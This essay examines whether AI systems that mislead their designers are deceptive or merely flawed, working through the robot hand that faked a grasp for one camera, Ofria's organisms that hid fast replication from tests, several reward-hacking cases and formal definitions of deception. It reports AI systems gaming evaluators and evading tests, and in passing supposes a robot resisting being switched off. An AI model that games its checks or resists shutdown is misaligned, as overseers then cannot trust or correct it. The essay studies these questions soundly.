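# When an AI system misleads a designer who misunderstood it: deception or incompetence?

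## The question and two cases that raise it

Engineers train an AI system by scoring its behaviour and strengthening whatever scores well. A system can score well by doing the task, or sometimes by doing something that only looks like the task to the people checking it. Those people then believe something false, for instance that a robot has picked up a ball. Researchers in AI safety, which studies harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems, disagree about how to describe such a case. Some say the system deceived the people who built it, and others attribute the false belief to incompetence. They disagree partly because they define deception differently.

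Two examples recur in this literature: a simulated robot hand from 2017 and a population of self-copying computer programs described in a 2018 collection. Both are primitive by present standards, but they remain useful because a reader can follow every step from the measurement to the false belief.

The *designer* is whoever sets the training signal and decides what the system is for. An *observer* is anyone who forms beliefs from the system's behaviour, such as a paid rater, a user, an opponent in a game, or the designer themselves.

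### Reward and proxies

The robot hand was trained with reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. After the system acts, a training algorithm uses a numerical score, called the reward, to adjust the system so that high-reward actions become more frequent. The system need not want the reward or have any notion of it.

Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, gives the example of NetHack. A player wins this game by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. Programs win so rarely that a reward for winning alone gives the training algorithm nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often reward the game score, which goes up as the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends. In a 2021 competition,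 many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

The score was a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of what the designer wants. It then failed in the way Goodhart's law describes, where a measure stops being a good one once people optimise it hard enough. As Dharna and colleagues point out, the NetHack programs had no knowledge that anyone objected to camping.

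### The robot hand

In June 2017 the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind published a method meant to spare designers from writing reward formulas. People would judge the system's behaviour directly instead. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), that using a simple proxy for a complex goal, or getting the goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour.

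*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes three processes that run side by side. A *policy*, the network that chooses actions, controls a simulated robot. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and picks the better one. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign scores that account for those choices, and the policy trains on those scores. The person needs to judge less than 1 per cent of what the robot does. One simulated robot learned a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify, from around 900 comparisons.

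In another experiment with the method, a robot was trained to grasp an object (a ball, in most later accounts) while evaluators watched from a single camera angle. The robot learned to put its hand in front of the object as seen from that angle, which looked like a grasp even though the hand was not holding anything. Evaluators approved, and their approval reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how the team noticed the problem, but reports that they fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. OpenAI mentions no change to the learning algorithm.

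The mathematics of the method helps to explain why extra rating from the same angle would probably not have exposed the trick. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the predictor assigns to two clips. Christiano and colleagues model the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If one clip's total reward is one unit higher than the other's, the predicted chance that the rater prefers it is about 73 per cent, and if the totals are equal, it is 50 per cent. Suppose one clip shows a real grasp and the other a staged one, and the rater cannot tell them apart. The rater's choices split evenly, or the rater marks a tie, and the best fit gives both clips the same reward. The training signal then does not favour the real grasp, which takes fine motor control, over the staged one, which takes only the right position.

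Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by raters by assuming in their model a 10 per cent chance that any given answer is random. That covers careless slips, but not the mistake that the camera angle produced every time. They also trained several reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons, and sent people the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. An error that every predictor had learned would cause no disagreement, so it would not lead to extra questions.

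### Ofria's organisms

The other case comes from digital evolution, in which researchers let computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the field, including one about Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University.

A digital organism is a list of instructions that runs on a virtual processor. In Avida, the most widely used platform for this research, some of the instructions copy the list into a new region of memory, according to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*. Occasional copying errors are mutations. Other instructions perform operations such as addition on binary numbers that the organism reads from its environment. Organisms compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants.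 This selection takes the place of the reward used in reinforcement learning.

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. Organisms in his system could benefit from robustness against harmful mutations, which interested him, and from performing computational tasks, which sped up their execution and therefore their copying. To separate the two effects, he tried to keep copying speed from increasing. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. The system deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent and otherwise returned it to the population.

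Replication rates stayed flat for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to climb. After some confusion, he found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared. They seemed not to replicate at all during tests, which Lehman and colleagues called "playing dead", but they replicated fast in the population, where the inputs were different.

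The obvious fix was to draw the test environment's inputs from the same random distribution as the normal one. This helped, but rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the accelerating tasks at random, only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test and surviving. In the simplest model, an organism that performs the task with probability $p$ passes the test with probability $1-p$ and then benefits a fraction $p$ of the time. The product $p(1-p)$ is greatest at one half. The real advantage was probably larger because the system tested only mutants, so once an organism passed, every accurately copied descendant could inherit the trait without another test.

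For his final fix, Ofria dropped the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

Later writers have classified this story differently. Lehman and colleagues put it under misspecified fitness functions, in which an experimenter selects for something other than what they had in mind. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey that counts both of these cases as deception, discusses it alongside the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the carmaker programmed its diesel engines to pollute less under test. The survey also calls Ofria's procedure a safety test, which is a little misleading because the procedure was an experimental control and fast copying endangered nobody. The Volkswagen case also differs because it involved engineers who knew what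 the software was for, whereas no one wrote the organisms' behaviour on purpose.

### Whose incompetence?

Someone who doubts that the hand or the organisms deceived anybody will probably call the episode a case of incompetence, but that leaves open who or what was incompetent.

Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and a co-author of the human-feedback paper, distinguished two kinds of AI failure in a July 2017 interview with Robert Wiblin, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. In the first, the system has the wrong objective. Amodei's example was a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. A program trained on points circled forever in a small lagoon full of targets and never finished the race, which was the correct solution to the problem as posed. In the second, the objective is right but something goes wrong in the learning.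 His example was a speech recognition system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech, which transcribes Americans perfectly but, without signaling the failure, does terribly with a British or Indian accent.

This report uses *designer's error* for failures like the boat's, in which the system does what training rewarded but the designer misunderstood the measure, the system or what the evidence shows. It uses *system's error* for failures like the speech recogniser's, in which the system misleads because it is mistaken or unable to do the task. A wrong transcript can give its reader a false belief, but training never rewarded wrong transcripts. The distinction is not always clear, since a person chose those 10,000 hours of recordings. A workable test is whether training favoured the misleading behaviour.

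The question of whether a system deceived its designer or was incompetent has three possible answers: deception, an error by the system, or an error by the designer. More than one can be true, because on some definitions a designer's badly chosen measure is what causes the deception.

The word "error" also does not imply that the designer was careless. Dharna and colleagues observe that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes, however long they have tested them. Nor does every designer's error leave someone with a false belief about what the system did. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a fault in a reward that was plainly visible. Several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins because a reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" persona gave higher scores to text that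 mentioned such creatures.

The hand's trick created a false belief because the training signal rewarded the appearance of a grasp as much as an actual grasp. There is some case for calling the trick a system's error, since the policy never acquired the motor skill that grasping requires, and a hand that could grasp well might have had less use for a trick. But inability alone would have produced visible fumbling, which evaluators would have marked down.

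The remedies support the same conclusion, because changing the measure while leaving the learner alone can show where a fault lies. OpenAI did roughly this with its white lines, and Ofria did it when he replaced his test. *CriticHack* (2026) did it in a controlled experiment on robots trained against learned visual judges, which are AI models that score a robot's performance in place of a human evaluator. On a drawer-opening task, training against a judge called Robometer raised the success rate, but it also raised the rate at which the robot acted on the wrong object, by 9.2 percentage points more than training on the true reward did. Training on the true reward raised only the success rate. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same in both conditions, so the extra failures came from the reward.

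This kind of evidence counts against the system's error as the whole explanation. It does much less to distinguish the designer's error from deception, because a system that was trying to fool its evaluators might also stop once they had a better view.

### Who believed what

To get further, we have to ask who held the false belief in each case, what produced it, and whether anything in the system represented it.

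In the robot experiment, the evaluator believed that the hand was holding the object in each clip. The researchers assumed more generally that an evaluator's approval would reliably indicate grasping, which was not true with only one camera. Ofria held both kinds of belief. He thought that particular mutants were no faster than their parents, and he assumed that a mutant's speed in a test was the same as its speed in the population.

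These beliefs have different causes. The hand's position on the screen produced the evaluator's belief about the clip, and the organisms' halting produced the low readings. But the designers trusted their measures before training began, so the systems' behaviour did not produce that trust and at most prolonged it. Anyone who says that a system misled its designer should specify which belief they mean.

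OpenAI reported the system's behaviour but no inspection of its networks, so whether they represented the evaluator's beliefs can only be inferred from how the method works. The policy in the human-feedback method takes in observations of the simulated scene, which does not include the evaluator, and outputs actions. Park and colleagues, who call the trick deception, accept that it arose without the system being explicitly aware of an evaluator. The reward predictor is a more interesting candidate, because its whole function is to model what a person will approve. But it could make its forecasts of approval, which were right, without any separate notion of whether the hand was holding the object. Without that notion, it is hard to see how it could represent the evaluator's belief as false.

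The organisms are the clearer case. The closest thing they had to a representation was a set of instructions that stopped copying when certain numbers arrived. Those numbers marked the test environment, so one could say that the organisms detected the test, but they contained nothing about Ofria or what Ofria would conclude. After the patch, the inputs no longer differed, so the organisms could not use them to detect the test, but random variation in behaviour was enough to get past the filter. Selection among random mutations produced this second evasion, although from the outside it looked like an opponent adapting after its first ploy failed. This suggests that renewed evasion after a repair is weak evidence of a plan.

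The choice of label matters because it determines what people look for and what they fix. An engineer who blamed the staged grasp on incompetence would train the hand for longer under the same camera, and would probably get a more polished version of the trick. An engineer who suspected deception in the full human sense would search the system for a representation of the evaluator's beliefs, and in Ofria's programs would find a rule about input numbers instead. The repairs that worked came from asking how the measure differed from what it was meant to measure. But that approach could fail if a system does represent what its observers believe and selects its behaviour by the effect on those beliefs. A designer who treats each incident as one more loophole may then keep closing loopholes without removing the cause.

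## Deception as misleading that benefits the system

On the *effect view*, a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in a way that benefits the system, whether or not it intends to. Ofria's organisms could therefore still count as deceptive, even though they contained nothing about Ofria. The view comes from biology, where researchers have long described deception by creatures with very little mind or none, so it is not just a convenience for engineers who cannot read a network's intentions.

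### Deception without a mind

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*. When a *Photinus* male arrives to mate, the *Photuris* female eats him. Some passion flowers carry structures that look like butterfly eggs about to hatch, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae feed on the plants, avoid them. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, treat both as clear cases of deception. A firefly probably has no intentions about what another firefly believes, and a flower has no intentions at all. Both cases still fit the definition of deception that Bond and Robinson (1988) gave in *The evolution of deception*, "false communication to the benefit of the communicator".

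Philosophers have traditionally defined deception more narrowly, as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the word "intentionally" separates deception from cases where a signal misleads somebody by accident. They argue that requiring a benefit to the sender can also exclude those cases. If an organism gains by sending a misleading signal, natural selection reinforces the sending, so it is no accident that receivers keep being misled. This is the best argument for the effect view, because the benefit requirement excludes accidents without requiring the sender to have a mind.

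In *When Your Artificial Intelligence Learns to Lie* (2020), Heather Roff, then a research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argued that an AI agent can deceive without understanding what deception is. Roff grants that an agent needs a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others want, believe and may do, to intend a deception, and judged that AI agents at the time lacked one. But such an agent can still learn to hide resources or send false information to reach a goal, so the deception is not always the work of a person using the agent as a tool. The agent can deceive by commission, as when it sends misinformation, or by omission. Roff's example of omission is a badly specified tax assistant that leaves income off a return to reduce the chance of owing money. The assistant would need to have learned that declaring less income means less tax, but it would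 not need a model of a tax inspector.

An earlier robot experiment came close to what Roff describes. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others there risked losing its place. A small neural network with ten inputs, three outputs and 30 connection weights controlled each robot. The researchers started from random weights and bred the robots for 500 generations, with 20 runs for each breeding rule.

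When the robots in a colony were genetically identical and the researchers bred from the best colonies, useful signals evolved. Robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. When the robots were unrelated and the researchers bred from the best individuals, robots tended to light up far from the food. Other robots still tended to approach the light in 17 of the 20 runs, and these colonies performed worse than colonies whose blue lights the researchers had disabled. The likely explanation is that early robots flashed at random, and because robots crowd around food, there was more blue light near it. Approaching blue light therefore helped robots find food, and lighting up elsewhere then drew competitors away.

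The same kind of network evolved helpful signals under one breeding rule and misleading ones under another, and a network with only 30 weights is unlikely to have a theory of mind. The experiment supports Roff's claim that a simple agent can acquire a signal because the signal misleads, though whether the misleading light counts as deception still depends on the definition. In a later study of omission, *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) found that robots competing for food quickly evolved to conceal its location. They never concealed it completely, because the pressure to hide information weakened as they revealed less of it.

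### What it takes to mislead

A definition that covers flowers and small networks cannot lean on the ordinary idea of belief. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in the 2010 book *Signals*, used probabilities instead. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who cannot observe the state chooses an action. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state $q$ is

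$$I(m,q) = \log_2 \frac{P(q \mid m)}{P(q)}$$

which is positive if the signal makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less so. For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. It is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Fallis and Lewis accept the general approach but think this test is too broad. Suppose a ball is under the second of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. Your probabilities for the ball's location go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The first cup, which is also empty, now seems more likely to hold the ball, so by Skyrms's test, seeing the empty third cup misinformed you, even though you learned something from it. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate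 overall.

The Brier score, one common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth. If the ball is under the second cup, the score starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.50 after you lift the third. A signal that moved your probabilities to (7/9, 2/9, 0) would raise the score to 1.21. That signal would mislead you, even though it correctly rules out the third cup.

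Once the fireflies' mimicry has settled into an equilibrium, a flash shows the male that a mate or a predator is nearby, but it doesn't change the relative probability of the two. Fallis and Lewis accept that, under this correction, the predator's flash is then sneaky but not deceptive, so the theory no longer covers one of the standard examples of deception it was meant to explain.

Fallis and Lewis also correct Skyrms's definition of benefit. Skyrms compares the sender's payoff with what the sender would get from a fully informed receiver. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, against 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so Skyrms would say that the sender benefits. But the sender's average payoff in that state is 4.5, so selection would make the signal rarer. If a sender sent it anyway, that might well be an accident. Fallis and Lewis therefore count only benefits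 that help explain why the signal persists. They also drop the requirement that the receiver suffer a loss, because that loss doesn't help explain why anyone sends the signal.

Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that deception benefit the deceiver. They define deception by function, where a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains why hearts exist. A state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming (or of keeping information from someone) and does misinform. The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention. This definition covers camouflage, which is arguably not a signal, and lies that people tell to help someone else at their own disadvantage. Krstić (2024), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, applies the same idea to people and concludes that even a human deceiver need not intend to deceive.

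### Three definitions for AI

The survey by Park and colleagues contains the loosest of the AI versions. It defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. According to an appendix, the system does not strictly need to have the goal of producing false beliefs, but those beliefs must be systematically related to some outcome involved in its training or functioning, rather than coincidental.

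Park and colleagues think there are good arguments for attributing beliefs and goals to current systems, because these attributions help predict what the systems do. But they try to show that their account of deception depends little on these attributions. If a language model only plays roles, it can still learn to play deceptive ones. If it only predicts the next word without understanding, researchers can still ask whether its predictions tend to give readers true or false beliefs.

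Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, adapt a definition from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. A system deceives a person if three things hold:

1. The person registers something from the system, which may include the system's withholding a signal.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was the case.
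3. X is not the case.

Searcy and Nowicki left out withheld signals because, in the situations they study, animals do not usually expect cooperation. Kenton and colleagues include such signals because people want AI systems to cooperate with them. White lies also count as deception, since the definition does not specify whether the person gains or loses.

They suggest two ways to measure the system's benefit. One is the training objective, so that a higher reward or a lower loss is a benefit. The other is the *mesa-objective*, the goal the system turns out to pursue, judging by its behaviour in conditions unlike its training. With either measure, an engineer can say whether a system benefits without first deciding whether it has intentions.

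*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives the most formal version of this definition. At time $t$, a signaler emits a signal $Y_t$, and a receiver forms a belief $X_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. The signal is deceptive if the action actually or potentially benefits the signaler, the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and the belief does not match what the signaler believes. Chen and colleagues call it sustained deception when a series of signals keeps the receiver's beliefs away from the truth and this increases the signaler's gain.

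### The robot hand under the formal definition

The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball fits most of this scheme without difficulty.

| Element | In the robot experiment |
|---|---|
| Signaler | The policy that controls the hand |
| Receiver | The evaluator, who sees the scene from one angle |
| Signal | A clip in which the hand is between the camera and the ball |
| Action | Picking that clip as the better of two |
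| Benefit | A higher score for such clips, so that training makes the pose more frequent |
| Time | The series of comparisons over which the evaluator keeps approving |

The evaluator believes that the hand is holding the ball, and that belief makes it reasonable to prefer the clip. The last condition is a problem because it compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's belief rather than with the facts. Chen and colleagues add that the receiver's belief may even be true. But OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that the policy had any belief about whether the ball was in its grip. Read literally, the condition cannot be applied to the hand, which is odd because Chen and colleagues present their definition as a way to avoid presupposing mental states. In their passage on sustained deception, they compare the receiver's beliefs with the truth instead, and on that reading the hand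 meets the condition. It also meets the definition of Kenton and colleagues, where it is enough that the ball was not in the hand.

The higher score was a benefit only in the sense that a gene benefits from making more copies of itself. It made the pose more common, but nothing in the robot was better off. Fallis and Lewis need this sense of "benefit", since the benefit condition is meant to explain why the misleading behaviour persists.

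For a behaviour to count as deception, the false belief must help the system get the reward. If reward alone were enough, every trained behaviour would qualify. The hand meets this condition because an evaluator who could see the gap between the hand and the ball would have had no reason to approve. The NetHack programs that stayed on the early levels don't meet it, because the game would have awarded them the same points whatever anyone believed.

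Ofria's organisms survived by passing an automatic test, and Ofria's belief about the mutants did not help them. If the receiver is the party whose response benefits the system, then the receiver was the test, and Ofria was someone who relied on its wrong results. Chen and colleagues allow that a receiver can be an evaluation system, but they take the idea too far when they offer the circling boat as an example of an agent that influences its reward function by signalling. The boat hit the targets it got points for, so the points counter recorded nothing false.

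### Does everything mislead?

Critics object that the view counts too much as deception. Almost anything a system says will make someone's beliefs about something less accurate, and a capable system could predict some of these effects. If one such effect is enough for deception, almost every output is deceptive, but requiring the listener to be wrong about everything would mean that no output is.

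Two teachers might both tell their pupils that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun. One uses the simple picture as a step towards a better one, while the other wants to keep the pupils confused enough to pay for extra lessons. The pupils may end up with the same beliefs, but most people would say that only the second teacher deceives them. The difference seems to lie entirely in the motive.

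The shell game answers part of this. Raising the probability of one false idea does not mislead someone whose overall picture has improved, so most ordinary explanations do not count as misleading. But Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that philosophers have not agreed on how to measure accuracy when there are three or more possibilities, and a measure also has to specify which questions matter. This reply also fails to distinguish the two teachers, because if the lesson improves one class's overall picture, it improves the other's as well.

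To tell the two teachers apart, someone who holds the effect view has to look at more than one lesson. The honest teacher will presumably drop the planetary picture when it starts to get in the way, while the dishonest one will keep it for as long as it sells lessons. Artiga and Paternotte can tell them apart within a single lesson. In their account, a person's intention can give an act its function, so only the dishonest teacher's simplification has the function of misinforming. But this makes motive matter again, at least for people.

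The reply is stronger for trained systems. Suppose two tutoring programs give the same simplified answer, but training rewarded one for its pupils' later exam results and the other for sales of further lessons. The second program keeps giving the answer because confused pupils buy more lessons, and an engineer could check this by examining and varying the reward. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that an animal's evolutionary fitness is hard to measure, whereas designers choose an AI system's objective and can measure it. The effect view still cannot distinguish two systems that were trained identically and behave identically in every situation but have different inner motives. Its defenders would probably reply that a motive with no effect on behaviour poses no risk.

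"Systematic" also has to mean more than "frequent". Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the machine trades and does not admit it. With biased coins it could do so nearly always, but nothing in the machine would select the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov concludes that the definition of Park and colleagues is useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining behaviour. Their appendix partly addresses this objection by requiring a systematic relation between the false beliefs and an outcome, which the coins lack.

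Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires intent, but he also proposes a test that the effect view can borrow. A trading system can give a false report by denying a trade it made, which protects its gains, or by admitting to a trade it never made, which gains it nothing. A merely unreliable system should not favour the false denial. If a system does favour it, that is evidence that the advantage helps to produce the denial.

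### Honest mistakes, hallucinations and bugs

The benefit condition excludes honest mistakes. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakes something harmless for a predator misinforms the group, but it doesn't deceive them, because such calls exist because they were correct often enough. The speech recogniser that garbles British accents is also making an error rather than deceiving. Kenton and colleagues give a practical reason for separating the two. Errors have too many causes for anyone to eliminate them all, but designers may be able to prevent deception, in this sense, by changing what benefits the system.

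Hallucinations, in which a language model produces fluent but made-up content, are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues describe a progression from error to deception. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an error. If a user happens to like the invented citation and rates the answer highly, the error has benefited the model by chance. Hallucination becomes deception when the false content grows more likely the more it benefits the model, recurs reliably in similar situations, and demonstrably changes what people believe and do to the model's advantage.

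These tests are sensible, but they do not give a fixed boundary. If a company trains a model on user ratings, a made-up answer that happened to be rated highly can lead the model to make up similar answers regularly, even though they read the same as before. The effect view therefore excludes hallucinations only as long as training does not reward them for being believed.

The definitions also disagree about repeated misconceptions. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a language model repeats a common misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles can give you arthritis, because it was trained to imitate text rather than to be truthful. Kenton and colleagues' definition would usually exclude this, because the model's loss went down when it predicted the text correctly, regardless of what any reader believed. Shkolnikov objects to the broader usage on similar grounds, comparing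 such cases to errors copied from Wikipedia. The narrower definition seems preferable because it separates copied errors, which call for better data, from rewarded falsehoods, which call for a different reward.

The functional account also excludes most ordinary bugs. If a fault keeps a smoke alarm's light green after the battery dies, the alarm misleads its owner every day but gains nothing from it. Suppose, though, that the manufacturer keeps making whichever designs draw the fewest complaints. Alarms that stay green would spread because their owners wrongly believe they work, much as camouflage spreads through a population of insects. On the functional account, these alarms would then be deceptive, even though no engineer intended it and each alarm has the same wiring fault. Holders of the effect view can accept this result, but it means that showing something is a bug doesn't rule out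 deception.

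## Deception as a false belief caused on purpose

On the *intention view*, to deceive someone is to cause them to have a false belief on purpose. A smoke alarm with a faulty light has no purposes, so it cannot deceive anyone. This matches ordinary usage, since few people would say that such an alarm had deceived them, even if the market had favoured alarms like it for years. The view also easily distinguishes the two teachers of the planetary atom. The view is harder to apply to trained systems, because doing so requires an account of what it would take for a network to have a purpose.

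### The standard definition and its rivals

The dictionary definition of "deceive" is "to cause to believe what is false". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon says this is much too broad, since a white object under red light would then deceive anyone who looked at it and thought it was red. The definition also covers false beliefs that people cause by accident. If Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis, she has deceived him by this definition.

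The traditional definition avoids this result by adding two conditions. The deceiver must cause the false belief intentionally, and must know or believe that it is false. Someone can deceive without speaking, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday to mislead a thief. A true statement can also deceive, if the speaker means the listener to draw a false conclusion from it. But an attempt to deceive counts as deception only if someone ends up with a false belief.

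Philosophers have challenged nearly every part of this definition, and two of the challenges matter for AI. Thomas Carson considered a version in which the deceiver doesn't have to believe the claim is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Under this version, Michael deceived her. A language model may often be in Michael's position, with no belief about whether what it tells a user is true or false.

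The other challenge is to the requirement that deception be intentional. Chisholm and Feehan (1977) allowed that people can deceive without meaning to. Krstić's functional account, restated in *A functional analysis of self-deception*, takes the middle position that deception need not be intended but is never an accident or a mistake. One of Krstić's examples is the women of Renaissance Venice who widened their pupils with an extract of belladonna to look beautiful. Modern studies suggest that wide pupils attract men because they signal sexual arousal, which the women could not have known. Krstić concludes that the women deceived their admirers without intending to.

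Carson would say that the women misled their admirers, because he uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intention and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, accepts that everyday speech is looser but thinks that philosophers need this distinction. Wehofsits also observes that most authors take the intention to deceive to be conscious. If deception required a conscious intention, we would have to settle whether an AI system was conscious before we could say whether it had deceived anyone. The researchers who brought the traditional definition into computer science avoided this problem by defining intention in terms of behaviour.

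### Belief and intention in a causal game

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) start from Carson's definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true. They then define "believe" and "intend" by what an agent would do if its situation were different.

A structural causal game is a diagram of a situation with probabilities attached. Some of its variables are chance events, some are the agents' decisions, and some are the agents' payoffs, called utilities. Arrows show which variables affect which others and what each agent can see when it decides. A researcher can change one part of the diagram, for instance by letting an agent see something that was hidden, and work out how the agents would then behave.

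Their main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. A target sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which pays off for the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if the target holds back, and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. A weak signaller therefore faces these payoffs:

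| Weak signaller's choice | Target attacks | Target holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |
| Defend | 0 | 2 |

In one equilibrium of this game (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own), the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would reveal its weakness and get 1 if it retreated. The target does best not to attack when it sees a defence, because nine in ten signallers are strong.

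Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. The target holds back, as it would if it knew the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it knew the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, and this belief is false one time in ten.

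An agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting, meaning it would have acted differently if the effect had already been achieved. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat, for a payoff of 3 instead of the 2 it gets by defending. It defends only because the target would otherwise attack, so it intends the target to hold back.

The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

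1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The signaller does not believe the proposition.

The third condition excludes sincere mistakes. A tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate will sometimes call a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to believe the call, but also believes it. The first condition excludes the case of a submarine captain who sends another submarine the true position of a minefield over a noisy channel. If the message arrives garbled, the other crew may steer into the mines. The captain intended to influence their course, but Ward and colleagues add that an agent intends only the best available outcome of whatever it influences, and steering into the mines was not the best available outcome.

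Oddly, this definition of belief implies that a strong signaller does not believe it is strong, even though it can see that it is, because it would defend whatever its type. The verdict on the weak signaller is still right, but the third condition is very easy to meet. Any system whose behaviour does not depend on a claim meets it, including a system that has no view about the claim. The first condition is therefore mainly what separates deception from other kinds of misleading.

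### Means and side effects

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed the account of intention further. In their simplest version, an agent that takes an action $a$ intends an outcome $o$ if some other action $a'$ would have been just as good for it, had $a'$ been certain to bring about $o$ as well. In terms of expected utility $U$, this means roughly that

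$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ o \text{ certain}] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

for an alternative that would otherwise have been worse. In the war game, retreating with no attack is worth 3 and defending is worth 2, so the weak signaller passes the test.

This version separates what an agent aims at from what it expects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were getting the money anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. Lawyers call this kind of intent direct, and some legal definitions add an indirect kind that covers near-certain side effects. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, so a system that could foresee a user's false belief but did not aim to cause it would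 not be deceiving that user.

Steps towards a goal count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were already certain. This matters for deception because hardly anyone wants to cause a false belief for its own sake. A swindler wants money, and the victim's false belief is a step towards getting it.

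An agent's intentions also depend on how it understands the situation. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it in that way, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

### Which condition the robot hand fails

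The second condition holds for the robot hand. The evaluator preferred the clip, as they would have if they had known the hand was holding the ball, and would have rated it lower if they had known the hand wasn't. The third condition probably holds too, because there is no sign that the policy had any belief about the ball, though we learn little from this.

The first condition fails. If the trained policy received no further training and the evaluator were certain to approve every clip, the policy's inputs would be the same as before, because they never included the evaluator, and the hand would go to the same place. The evaluator's approval was therefore not the policy's reason for the pose in the sense that the definition requires. The example of Louis also supports this conclusion, since an agent can intend to influence only what appears in its own picture of the world, and there is no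 sign that an evaluator appeared in the policy's.

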